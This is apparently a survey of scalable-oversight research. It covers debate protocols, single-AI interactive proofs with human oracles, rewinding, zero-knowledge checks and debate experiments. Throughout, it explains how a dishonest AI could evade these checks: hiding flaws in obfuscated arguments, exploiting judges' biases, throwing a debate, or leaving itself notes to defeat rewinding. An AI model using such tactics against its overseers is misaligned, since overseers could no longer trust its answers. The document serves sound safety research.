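In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, before judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules. To stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions, they made each side list its claims and then confined the next round to one of them. To stop debaters from changing what an earlier statement meant, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and because the copy has no access to the later debate, it can't adjust its answers to fit.

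No change to the rules solved the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Bob can't tell which one without factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If he guesses, he has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false one, and Alice then divides the range he picked into 1,000 more.

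Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for hiding a flaw in an argument for any false claim X. Alice picks another statement P that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts two things:

1. P implies X.
2. If P implies X, then X is true.

Suppose Alice defends a claim X by asserting that P implies X and that not-P implies X. Together these prove X. If X is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if P is true, and the second if P is false. Her opponent, Bob, therefore can't say which one is wrong unless he knows whether P is true. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way with a new P, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

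The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments and found that less than half of each tree already contained 20 to 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument turns out to be right, but so does almost every step in an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says the argument probably contains a fatal flaw and the other says it probably doesn't.

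Barnes and Christiano admit that the example with prime numbers is easy to see through, since a judge could learn that finding factors is extremely hard and that Bob's failure to point to one therefore proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument takes a strange route, but she can't easily turn this experience into steps that a layperson can check.

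They conclude that if an honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with it. In complexity theory terms, debate then reaches the class *MA* rather than PSPACE. MA contains the problems whose solutions have written arguments of polynomial length that a fast randomized algorithm can check in full. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger.

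### Writing out the whole argument

The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) make Alice write down every step of her argument, to stop her from hiding a flaw. Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract of 2,000 clauses, and deciding whether each clause is fair requires human judgement. Alice writes out her whole argument that the contract is fair, including the verdict she predicts a human would give on each clause. Bob reads it, makes his own predictions and points to one step where he thinks Alice is wrong. A human then rules only on that step.

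Bob may have to check all 2,000 clauses, but the human checks only one. The paper proves that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest side can also win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice's false argument about RSA-2048 no longer works, because she would have to write out the result of every trial division, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ of them.

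People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also covers human judges whose verdicts are partly random. Completeness means that an honest Alice wins with probability at least c when her claim is true. Soundness means that Alice wins with probability at most s when her claim is false. Here c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate can widen the gap. If c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, the majority result of 101 independent debates has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

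The competition between the debaters is essential. Complexity theorists have shown that a fast judge can check extremely long computations by questioning a single untrusted system, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems of this kind fail when the computation depends on a black box such as human judgement. Checking a single system in such cases therefore needs further assumptions.

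The method can establish a claim only if somebody could write out a complete argument for it that humans could check step by step. A programming agent defending its code would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which was that the debaters examine only a tiny part of an argument too long for anyone to write out. A system also can't use the method if it recognises good code from experience but can't explain how.

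### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow a single path, but they no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A round goes like this:

1. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
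3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The next round is about that sub-claim.

At each stage, the rules compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probability that follows from his estimates for its parts. If the two differ, Alice earns a reward if she predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses the same amount if she predicted it incorrectly. A human gives a verdict only in the last round.

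If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can express his uncertainty in the probabilities he assigns. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average she gains nothing. To come out ahead on average, she would have to know something about the flaw that Bob's estimates leave out.

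An honest Alice wins because a dishonest Bob can't lie forever without being caught. If he gives a true claim a low probability, he must either give its parts low probabilities too or contradict himself. If he keeps lying until the last round, the human verdict exposes him. Each round counts for much more than the one before (80 times as much in one setting covered by the paper's formula), so what Alice gains when Bob is caught outweighs everything she lost earlier.

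This works only if Alice's argument is *stable*. In the paper's main theorem, an argument is stable if changing the probabilities of the sub-claims by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2. If an argument has 21 steps that must all be right, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 95% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 34%. Bob could therefore claim that a true conclusion is probably false while being only 5 percentage points off on each step. Alice would gain little by correcting him on any one of them. If the conclusion instead needs only a majority of 21 findings to be right, it remains almost certain after the same change.

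Replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. Stability itself is needed only for completeness, since Bob can beat false arguments whether or not they are stable. But developers who create stability by voting also rely on independence to make the conclusion correct. For example, five studies that use the same faulty data might look like five separate reasons to believe the conclusion.

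Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her honest argument, and Bob needs more computing power than she does. If each step has q sub-claims, the paper's bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2²𐞥, because his strategy has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This factor is about a million for 10 sub-claims and about a trillion for 20. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists by repeatedly correcting the errors that Alice could exploit. These corrections use the true answers, so nobody could build the strategy this way in practice, and training would have to find it.

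Each debate needs only one human verdict, but Alice's average reward is only about 1/n higher when she is honest than when she is dishonest, where n is the length of the question. Developers would therefore need roughly n debates to get a useful training signal. If Bob picked sub-claims at random, developers could need a number of debates equal to n raised to some higher power.

Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of their paper, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. A protocol can always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had described was how to reject obfuscated arguments while still accepting honest ones that look similar.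 She thought the new protocol didn't solve their original examples.

Barnes also considers the stability condition quite strong, since it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that requires every step to be correct. She sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or someone may design a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument is flawed. Irving agreed with her and said he wanted more experiments with human participants. He told another reader that the theory requires Bob to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't answer.

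### Sampling from arguments that can survive some errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that applies to the same kinds of argument but doesn't use probability estimates. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob first checks how much small errors could change the conclusion. If they could change it too much, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities set by the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend her answer in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the remaining claim.

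Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and both sides agree to accept it if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are lies, which is just over 1/6 of all 99 sub-claims. Bob doesn't know which ones are lies, but if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a lie.

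Alice then has to defend that lie by dividing it into further sub-claims. If the argument has the same structure at each of three levels, Bob has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, chance of following the lies to the bottom. If he does, the human sees a false claim and Alice loses. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss shows that Alice is dishonest. Running the debate about 190 times would give about a 95% chance of catching a dishonest Alice, although the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

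Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single lie would reverse the majority, so Bob can't be confident without checking all 50. One random check at each of three levels might catch her only once in 125,000 debates. Bob therefore objects that the argument is too sensitive and wins at once, without finding a lie.

| Papers that Alice says support her, out of 99 | Fewest lies if her conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Chance of following lies through three levels |
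|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 8 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 1 in 17 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |

Li and colleagues extend this to arguments that combine their sub-claims in other ways. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of these weights is called the *fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ. In a majority of 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, because reversing the majority takes 17 errors. So ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion needs all 99 sub-claims to be true, a single error can reverse it, and ρ is 99.

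Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her lies would reverse it, so the lies have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to ρ, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. He needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion but doesn't have to judge whether any of them is true.

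Requiring arguments to be stable makes honest debate harder. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice can't win with this argument and has to find a more stable one. She must also know the right answer to every sub-claim, which means 99 at each level, or 297 per debate in the three-level example. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that relies on uncertain human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. That is reasonable for evidence from the social sciences, but a long mathematical proof can be sound even though a single wrong step would invalidate it.

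### How strong the guarantees are

Both of the recent protocols reward honesty, but the prover-estimator protocol guarantees only a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Bob can beat any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, but he may need a different reply to each one. If training changes how Alice lies, Bob may have to learn a new reply before he can win again.

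In the newer protocol, Bob can use the same sampling method against every Alice. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, since an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob almost always wins if the debate is repeated often enough. A Bob who knew where the lie was could do better in a single debate by going straight to it, but with enough repetition he doesn't need to. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with a dominant strategy than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

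The guarantees also cover different sets of questions. In the prover-estimator protocol, Alice answers more than a fraction 1−4ε of questions correctly at equilibrium, or more than 96% when ε is 1%. The errors, fewer than 4% in this example, need not be random and might include every question about one kind of security flaw. The newer protocol's *worst-case* guarantee holds for each question separately.

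| Protocol | What an honest Alice needs | Computing power | Human verdicts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The answer to a problem in PSPACE | Unlimited for both sides | One small check per debate | Every question, against any opponent |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A complete written argument | Enough to write and check the whole argument | A fixed number, however long the argument | Every question, against any opponent |
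| Prover-estimator debate | A stable argument, with an answer to every sub-claim | Bob needs more than Alice, by a factor that includes 2²𐞥 | One per debate, with about n debates for a training signal | On average over questions, if Bob can adapt to Alice |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | A stable argument, with an answer to every sub-claim | Alice answers q sub-claims at each of d levels | One per debate, with about ρᵈ debates to catch a lie | Every question, against any opponent |

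Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better with the same argument. If the argument has d levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most δ must ask the black box at least (1−2δ)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error probability of 5%, that is 58 questions.

The proof compares two worlds that differ in how humans would judge a few of the claims at the bottom of the tree. The differences are just enough to reverse the conclusion, and they affect the claims that the checker is least likely to examine. The checker can't tell which world it is in until it asks about one of those claims. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole tree. It also counts Bob's own predictions of human verdicts as questions, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient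 debate, where the human may rule only once but Bob has to check the whole argument.

A better protocol would therefore have to use some knowledge of how human verdicts are related, so that the checker could infer some from others. The classical proofs that let a fast judge check a single system do something like this by using the code of the computation. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for human judgement, which would amount to reading the code that people run on. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human verdicts would be enough.

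### When the human judge is wrong in a predictable way

In all these theorems, a claim at the bottom of the tree counts as true if the human oracle accepts it. So the debate can only show what follows from human verdicts, including mistaken ones.

Random mistakes by the judge are manageable. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time in the three-level example. An honest Alice would then have about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove that she lied. But she would lose only 1% of her debates, compared with about 2.5% for a dishonest Alice. Several hundred more debates would distinguish the two fairly reliably.

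Systematic mistakes can't be averaged out like this. Suppose 17 of the 66 papers use a statistical method that is invalid but that reviewers have learned to trust. Only 49 papers support Alice's claim, so it is false. Bob still has about a 26% chance of picking one of the 17, but the human will approve it, so Alice wins however many times they repeat the debate. Stability gives some protection. If Alice could list 80 papers and 17 were invalid, 63 would remain and her conclusion would still be right. The amount of protection depends on how many verdicts share the same error, which the protocol doesn't measure.

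*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) splits the problem into two parts. A protocol is a shortcut for a much larger process, in which humans would answer every question in a tree of questions and a fixed procedure would combine their answers. Debate theorems address whether the shortcut gives the same result as the full process. The safety of the full process is a separate assumption, which must hold despite random and systematic errors in the human answers.

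In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who tend to believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can word them to exploit this bias. Bob could try to predict the biased verdicts instead of the truth, but those verdicts may contradict each other. Alice could then fault him either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that a bias like this can make the full process unsafe before the protocol is applied, although some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

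The original proposal discussed *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no true reply that the judge would accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. A vote wouldn't remove a bias that the judges share. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

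Training may also steer arguments towards these weak points. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI systems that do safety research would concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Debate is supposed to counter this by rewarding Bob for exposing such mistakes, but he gains nothing by pointing out an error that the judge can't recognise. The paper adds that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In his reply to Steiner, Irving gave safety research as a case where human bias is a particular concern, because several organisations plan to use these methods to supervise it and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

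## Can a cheap judge check one AI that has no honest opponent?

Every guarantee for debate assumes that one side plays honestly. In the debate about how many primes lie between 0 and 63, Bob exposed Alice's false count of 19 by always picking a half that she had miscounted. If he had picked the numbers from 0 to 31, where her count of 11 was right, she could have told the truth from then on and won. Bob might do this because he can't find the error, or because he wants Alice to win. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. A developer who doubts whether any of its models is trustworthy can't count on having an honest debater, especially if both debaters are copies of the same model.

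An *interactive proof* lets a judge test a single untrusted AI's claim by asking it random questions, with no opponent. Suppose an AI claims that two recordings that sound identical to the judge are different. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, plays it and asks the AI which it was. The AI can always tell if the recordings differ, but if they are identical it can only guess, and it has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge can therefore be almost certain that the recordings differ, even though it can't hear the difference.

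### Why the classical theorems don't cover human judgement

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class that the original debate protocol reaches. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, so "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas give the usual results when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 5. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a lie about a single yes-or-no value changes the values almost everywhere else. The judge can catch the lie by asking about a few random points.

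This method fails when the computation calls an oracle such as human judgement, a laboratory test or the web, because nobody can write out the oracle's inner workings as a formula. Someone can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but human judgement has no value at the extra points where the judge would ask its questions. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when everyone in the protocol can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle's answers are. The theorem that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues cite the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

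According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol lets a judge check, with little work, every computation that calls an oracle. This holds even if the protocol only has to withstand cheats with limited computing power. Suppose an AI asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer reverses the report, but a judge who repeats 1,000 of the questions has only one chance in 1,000 of finding a single false answer. In a debate, an honest opponent could point to that answer.

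The impossibility result uses an oracle whose answers are random. Protocols for a single AI avoid the result by adding an assumption about either the computation or the oracle.

### Computations that survive some false answers

Chen and colleagues give protocols for *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result.

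Suppose a regulator wants to know whether most of the million messages a company sent to its customers were accurate, and only 440,000 were. An AI labels every message, and the oracle is an expert who can assess any single message. To report a majority, the AI must label more than 500,000 messages as accurate, so at least 60,001 of its labels must be false. If the regulator picks a label at random and asks the expert to check it, the chance of exposing the lie is therefore at least 6%.

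In general, a wrong result requires more than a fraction ε of false answers. A single random check then misses them with probability less than 1−ε, and k checks all miss with probability less than (1−ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.05 and 100 checks, this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The number of checks depends on ε but hardly at all on how many answers there are, as long as there are many more answers than checks. For a million answers:

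| Answers the AI must falsify | Chance that a lie escapes 100 checks | Checks needed to reduce this to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 5 billion | 21 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 90 |
| 1% | 37% | about 460 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 4,600 |
| A single answer | 99.99% | 990,000 |

Random checks alone leave the AI two ways to cheat. It could wait to see which answers the judge picks and correct only those, or it could give true answers and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. The protocol prevents both:

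1. The AI runs the computation and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It can't later show a different entry without breaking the cryptography.
3. It proves that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks random entries, the AI reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle. If any answer differs, the judge rejects the claim.

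Step 3 makes no oracle calls because the record supplies all the answers, so classical methods work there. Only step 4 uses the oracle. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, or 40 when ε is 0.05, which miss a lie about 13% of the time. More checks lower that rate.

A false answer early in a computation can change which questions come later. For example, if an AI wrongly says that a message mentions no refund, it may never have to ask whether the refund was legal. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the oracle's answer to the same recorded question, even if an honest run would have asked a different one. A robust computation must still reach the right result when the questions change in this way.

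The paper also has a version that doesn't rely on cryptography and works against an AI with unlimited computing power. It needs few oracle questions too, but the judge's computing time grows with the number of answers the AI could falsify without affecting the result. With a million answers and ε = 0.05, that number is 50,000. This version therefore saves much more expert time than computing time.

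Both versions reject after a single mismatch, so an honest AI can't make any mistakes. In the paper, it avoids them by asking the oracle every question. In practice, the AI would have to predict the expert's answers, because asking an expert about a million messages would defeat the purpose. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, it would pass 100 checks only about 37% of the time. If the regulator instead made 400 checks and allowed up to ten mismatches, the honest AI would pass more than 99% of the time, while an AI that gave 5% false answers would pass only about 1% of the time.

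Chen and colleagues' other setting drops the robustness requirement and assumes that the oracle is a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. If even one answer is false, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the judge needs to query the oracle only once, at a random point. If the polynomials have degree at most a million and there are 2⁶⁴ points to choose from, the judge misses a false answer about once in 18 trillion attempts. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing its value at a new point generally means combining every entry in the database, and somebody trustworthy has to do that. There is no known way to express human judgement as a low-degree polynomial.

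### Restoring the AI to a saved state

The fingerprint is meant to stop the AI from changing its record to suit the judge's questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves this without cryptography. A developer that runs an AI on its own machines can save the model's state and restore it later. The judge lets the AI finish its record, saves its state and asks for one entry. Before asking for another, the judge restores the saved state, so the AI doesn't remember the earlier question and can't adapt its next answer to it. Its answers from that state are therefore fixed, as if it had written them all down in advance. Barnes and Christiano similarly proposed questioning saved copies of a debater.

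This works only if no record of the earlier questions survives outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file or message another agent could leave itself a note and read it after each restore. The developer would then have to restore the files and the other agents too, for instance by running the agent in a virtual machine and saving the whole machine.

The AI must also show that its result follows from the recorded answers. It encodes all its working with an error-correcting code, so any two different records differ in a large share of places. The judge can then test the working by reading a few parts of it, with a restore before each reading.

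In one run, the judge accepts a wrong result at most a third of the time and uses about 1.8/ε oracle questions, or 36 when ε is 0.05. Five runs reduce the chance to at most 1 in 243. The judge must read a description of the computation once, but can reuse this work for every later input. After that, its computing time depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. The AI's computing time grows only in proportion to the original computation. The guarantee holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power, whereas cryptography rests on unproven assumptions. Guan and colleagues mention AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken some of those assumptions if correct.

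Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that sees only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation ran it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether a majority of the answers favoured a given digit. The table shows medians over 50 images, or slightly fewer for the two largest sizes. Times are multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

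| Oracle answers in the computation | Oracle questions from the judge | Judge's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (2⁸) | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 76 | 46× | 117× |
| 4.2 million (2²²) | 76 | 1.17× | 61× |
| 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67.1 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

Across all ten sizes, the median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, typically 76, because ε stayed at about 0.31. Each check therefore misses a lie with probability at most 0.69, and the chance that all 76 miss it is less than one in a trillion. The judge saved computing time only above about seven million answers. The researchers had worked out the classifier's answers beforehand, so each query took almost no time. With a real oracle, the judge would start saving time at much smaller computations.

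The result provides little evidence about how often real tasks are robust, because the researchers chose images for which ε was at least 1/8 at the smallest size. They also acknowledge that the judge didn't need a prover for this task. It could have found which way the majority leaned by putting about as many random questions to the classifier itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation, unlike this one, processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

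The other experiment compared speeds on a computation with no oracle, the hash function BLAKE3. Flock, a leading proof system for such computations, uses cryptography to prevent the prover from changing its record. Guan and colleagues replaced this with rewinding, and the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest input. Part of the gain came from a less strict security setting. A cheating prover can retry against Flock in private any number of times, but it gets only one attempt per run when the judge controls the machine, so the researchers accepted a chance of error of about one in a trillion. In both experiments the prover was an ordinary program, and the researchers assumed that saving and restoring its state took no work. Restoring a large AI model would require copying its state before every question.

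### Checking a claim about secret data

A judge that checks random answers also sees the questions, which may be confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* gives the example of an AI that reads an employee's medical records and reports that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to know that a physician's judgement supports this, but has no right to see the records. A *zero-knowledge* proof would convince the employer that the claim is true without revealing anything else.

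The paper proves that some computations with an oracle have no such proof, even if the judge may run for much longer than the computation. In a simplified version, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every one of a long list of laboratory tests. The only way to learn a test result is to submit the molecule's structure, and the results follow no pattern. A cheat could pick any molecule and behave exactly as an honest company would if that molecule had passed every test. The judge can't tell the two cases apart unless it submits the molecule for a test. To catch a cheat, the judge must therefore learn the molecule's structure, so it also learns an honest company's secret.

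An opponent doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together are in the same position as a single judge, so the same proof applies.

In the paper's solution, the oracle (here, the physician) signs each question and answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The AI then proves that it has medical records and signed answers that together support its conclusion, without revealing any of them. The judge can check the proof quickly without consulting the physician. This works without an honest opponent, even if the computation isn't robust.

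Instead, everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key private. The signer also sees every question. Signatures save the judge's time, but the oracle, here the physician, still has to answer every question in the computation because the AI can't sign its own predictions. Signatures are therefore most useful when the oracle is a database, another model or a laboratory that would run the tests anyway.

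The table below compares the resources the five methods need, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. The second row is for a computation with d rounds of oracle questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers.

| Method | What it assumes | Oracle questions from the judge | Judge's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks with a fingerprint | Robust computation, secure cryptography | 1/ε | Grows with input length and 1/ε |
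| Random checks without cryptography | Robust computation | d/ε | Also grows with the number of oracle answers |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial oracle, secure cryptography | 1 | Grows with input length |
| Rewinding | Robust computation, no memory outside the saved state | 1/ε | Grows with input and output length and 1/ε, after a one-time preparation |
| Signed answers | Honest signer, secure cryptography | None | Much less than the full computation |

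### Which judging tasks are robust?

Li and colleagues require stable arguments, and Chen and colleagues likewise think a result shouldn't depend on a few fallible human answers. But Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust, and neither their paper nor the rewinding experiments tested any.

Good candidates are results that add up many small judgements, such as whether a long translation is mostly accurate or whether a tutoring system usually gives sound advice. Even these are robust only if the result isn't close. If 499,000 of the company's million messages were accurate, 1,001 false labels would be enough to make it seem that most were, and checking 100 messages would miss all the false labels about 90% of the time.

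The judge usually doesn't know in advance how close the result is. Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly because they had all the classifier's answers. A regulator could instead accept the claim only if the AI labels at least 55% of the messages as accurate. If the true share is below half, more than 5% of the labels must be false, and 100 checks will almost always find a false one. But an honest AI then can't prove a true claim that holds only narrowly, which is also a limit of debate protocols that require stable arguments.

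Many important claims depend on a single fact. For example, one security hole makes a program unsafe, and one failed toxicity test rules out a drug. Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses and one of them would ruin the client. To make the contract look safe, the AI has to lie about only that clause, and checking 100 clauses at random would catch the lie only 5% of the time. If 200 clauses were unfair and the AI called them all fair, the same number of checks would almost certainly catch it lying. Random checks are good at detecting widespread flaws but easily miss an isolated one. A large enough penalty might still deter the AI from hiding an isolated flaw, but passing the checks would be weak evidence that the contract is safe.

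Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make a single lie easier to find. If five people assess each of the 2,000 clauses, the AI must falsify three of the 10,000 answers to hide the ruinous clause. That is 0.03%, compared with 0.05% when one person assesses each clause. Asking about the ruinous clause hundreds of times would work, but a judge who knew which clause it was could just read it. Other kinds of redundancy may do better, and Chen and colleagues list a formal theory of this as an open problem.

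All these protocols also assume that the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. The regulator can state exactly how the labels determine the verdict, but nobody can yet write down a procedure for deciding whether a research plan is promising, even a procedure that could consult experts at every step. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could check a single AI on such tasks.

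## Do debate and layered oversight hold up with trained models?

The judge in a debate experiment is a person or language model, so the experiment doesn't need a formal description of how the judge decides. Experiments can therefore test whether the debaters find the decisive points and whether the judge gets those points right, both of which the theorems assume.

Many early experiments used questions about a long story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong. Judges did better with debate, and their accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with more persuasive consultants. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the AI judge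 in this comparison was too easily persuaded and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues then trained a better calibrated judge and a model to debate in front of it, and debate was still the only method where stronger debaters clearly improved the judge's accuracy. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits on tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything it needed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden story rather than from better checking.

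### Why the judge's accuracy can mislead

Suppose a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time, whichever side the consultant argues. If the consultant argues for the wrong side in half of the cases, the judge is right half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the consultant instead chooses its own side and chooses correctly 95% of the time, the same judge is right 86% of the time. The judge is just as easy to fool, but its accuracy is higher because the consultant argues for the wrong side less often.

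*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look very accurate, although it involves no oversight.

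They propose measuring the *agent score difference* (ASD) instead, which shows how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Then

ASD = log p_T − log p_F,

where p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_F the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so honesty pays a little better than lying. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the ASD is 0. A negative ASD would mean that lying pays better. In a debate where two copies of one model speak at the same time, the judge sees the same arguments in both runs, so p_F is 1 − p_T and the ASD carries the same information as the judge's own score. Only in other protocols can the two come apart.

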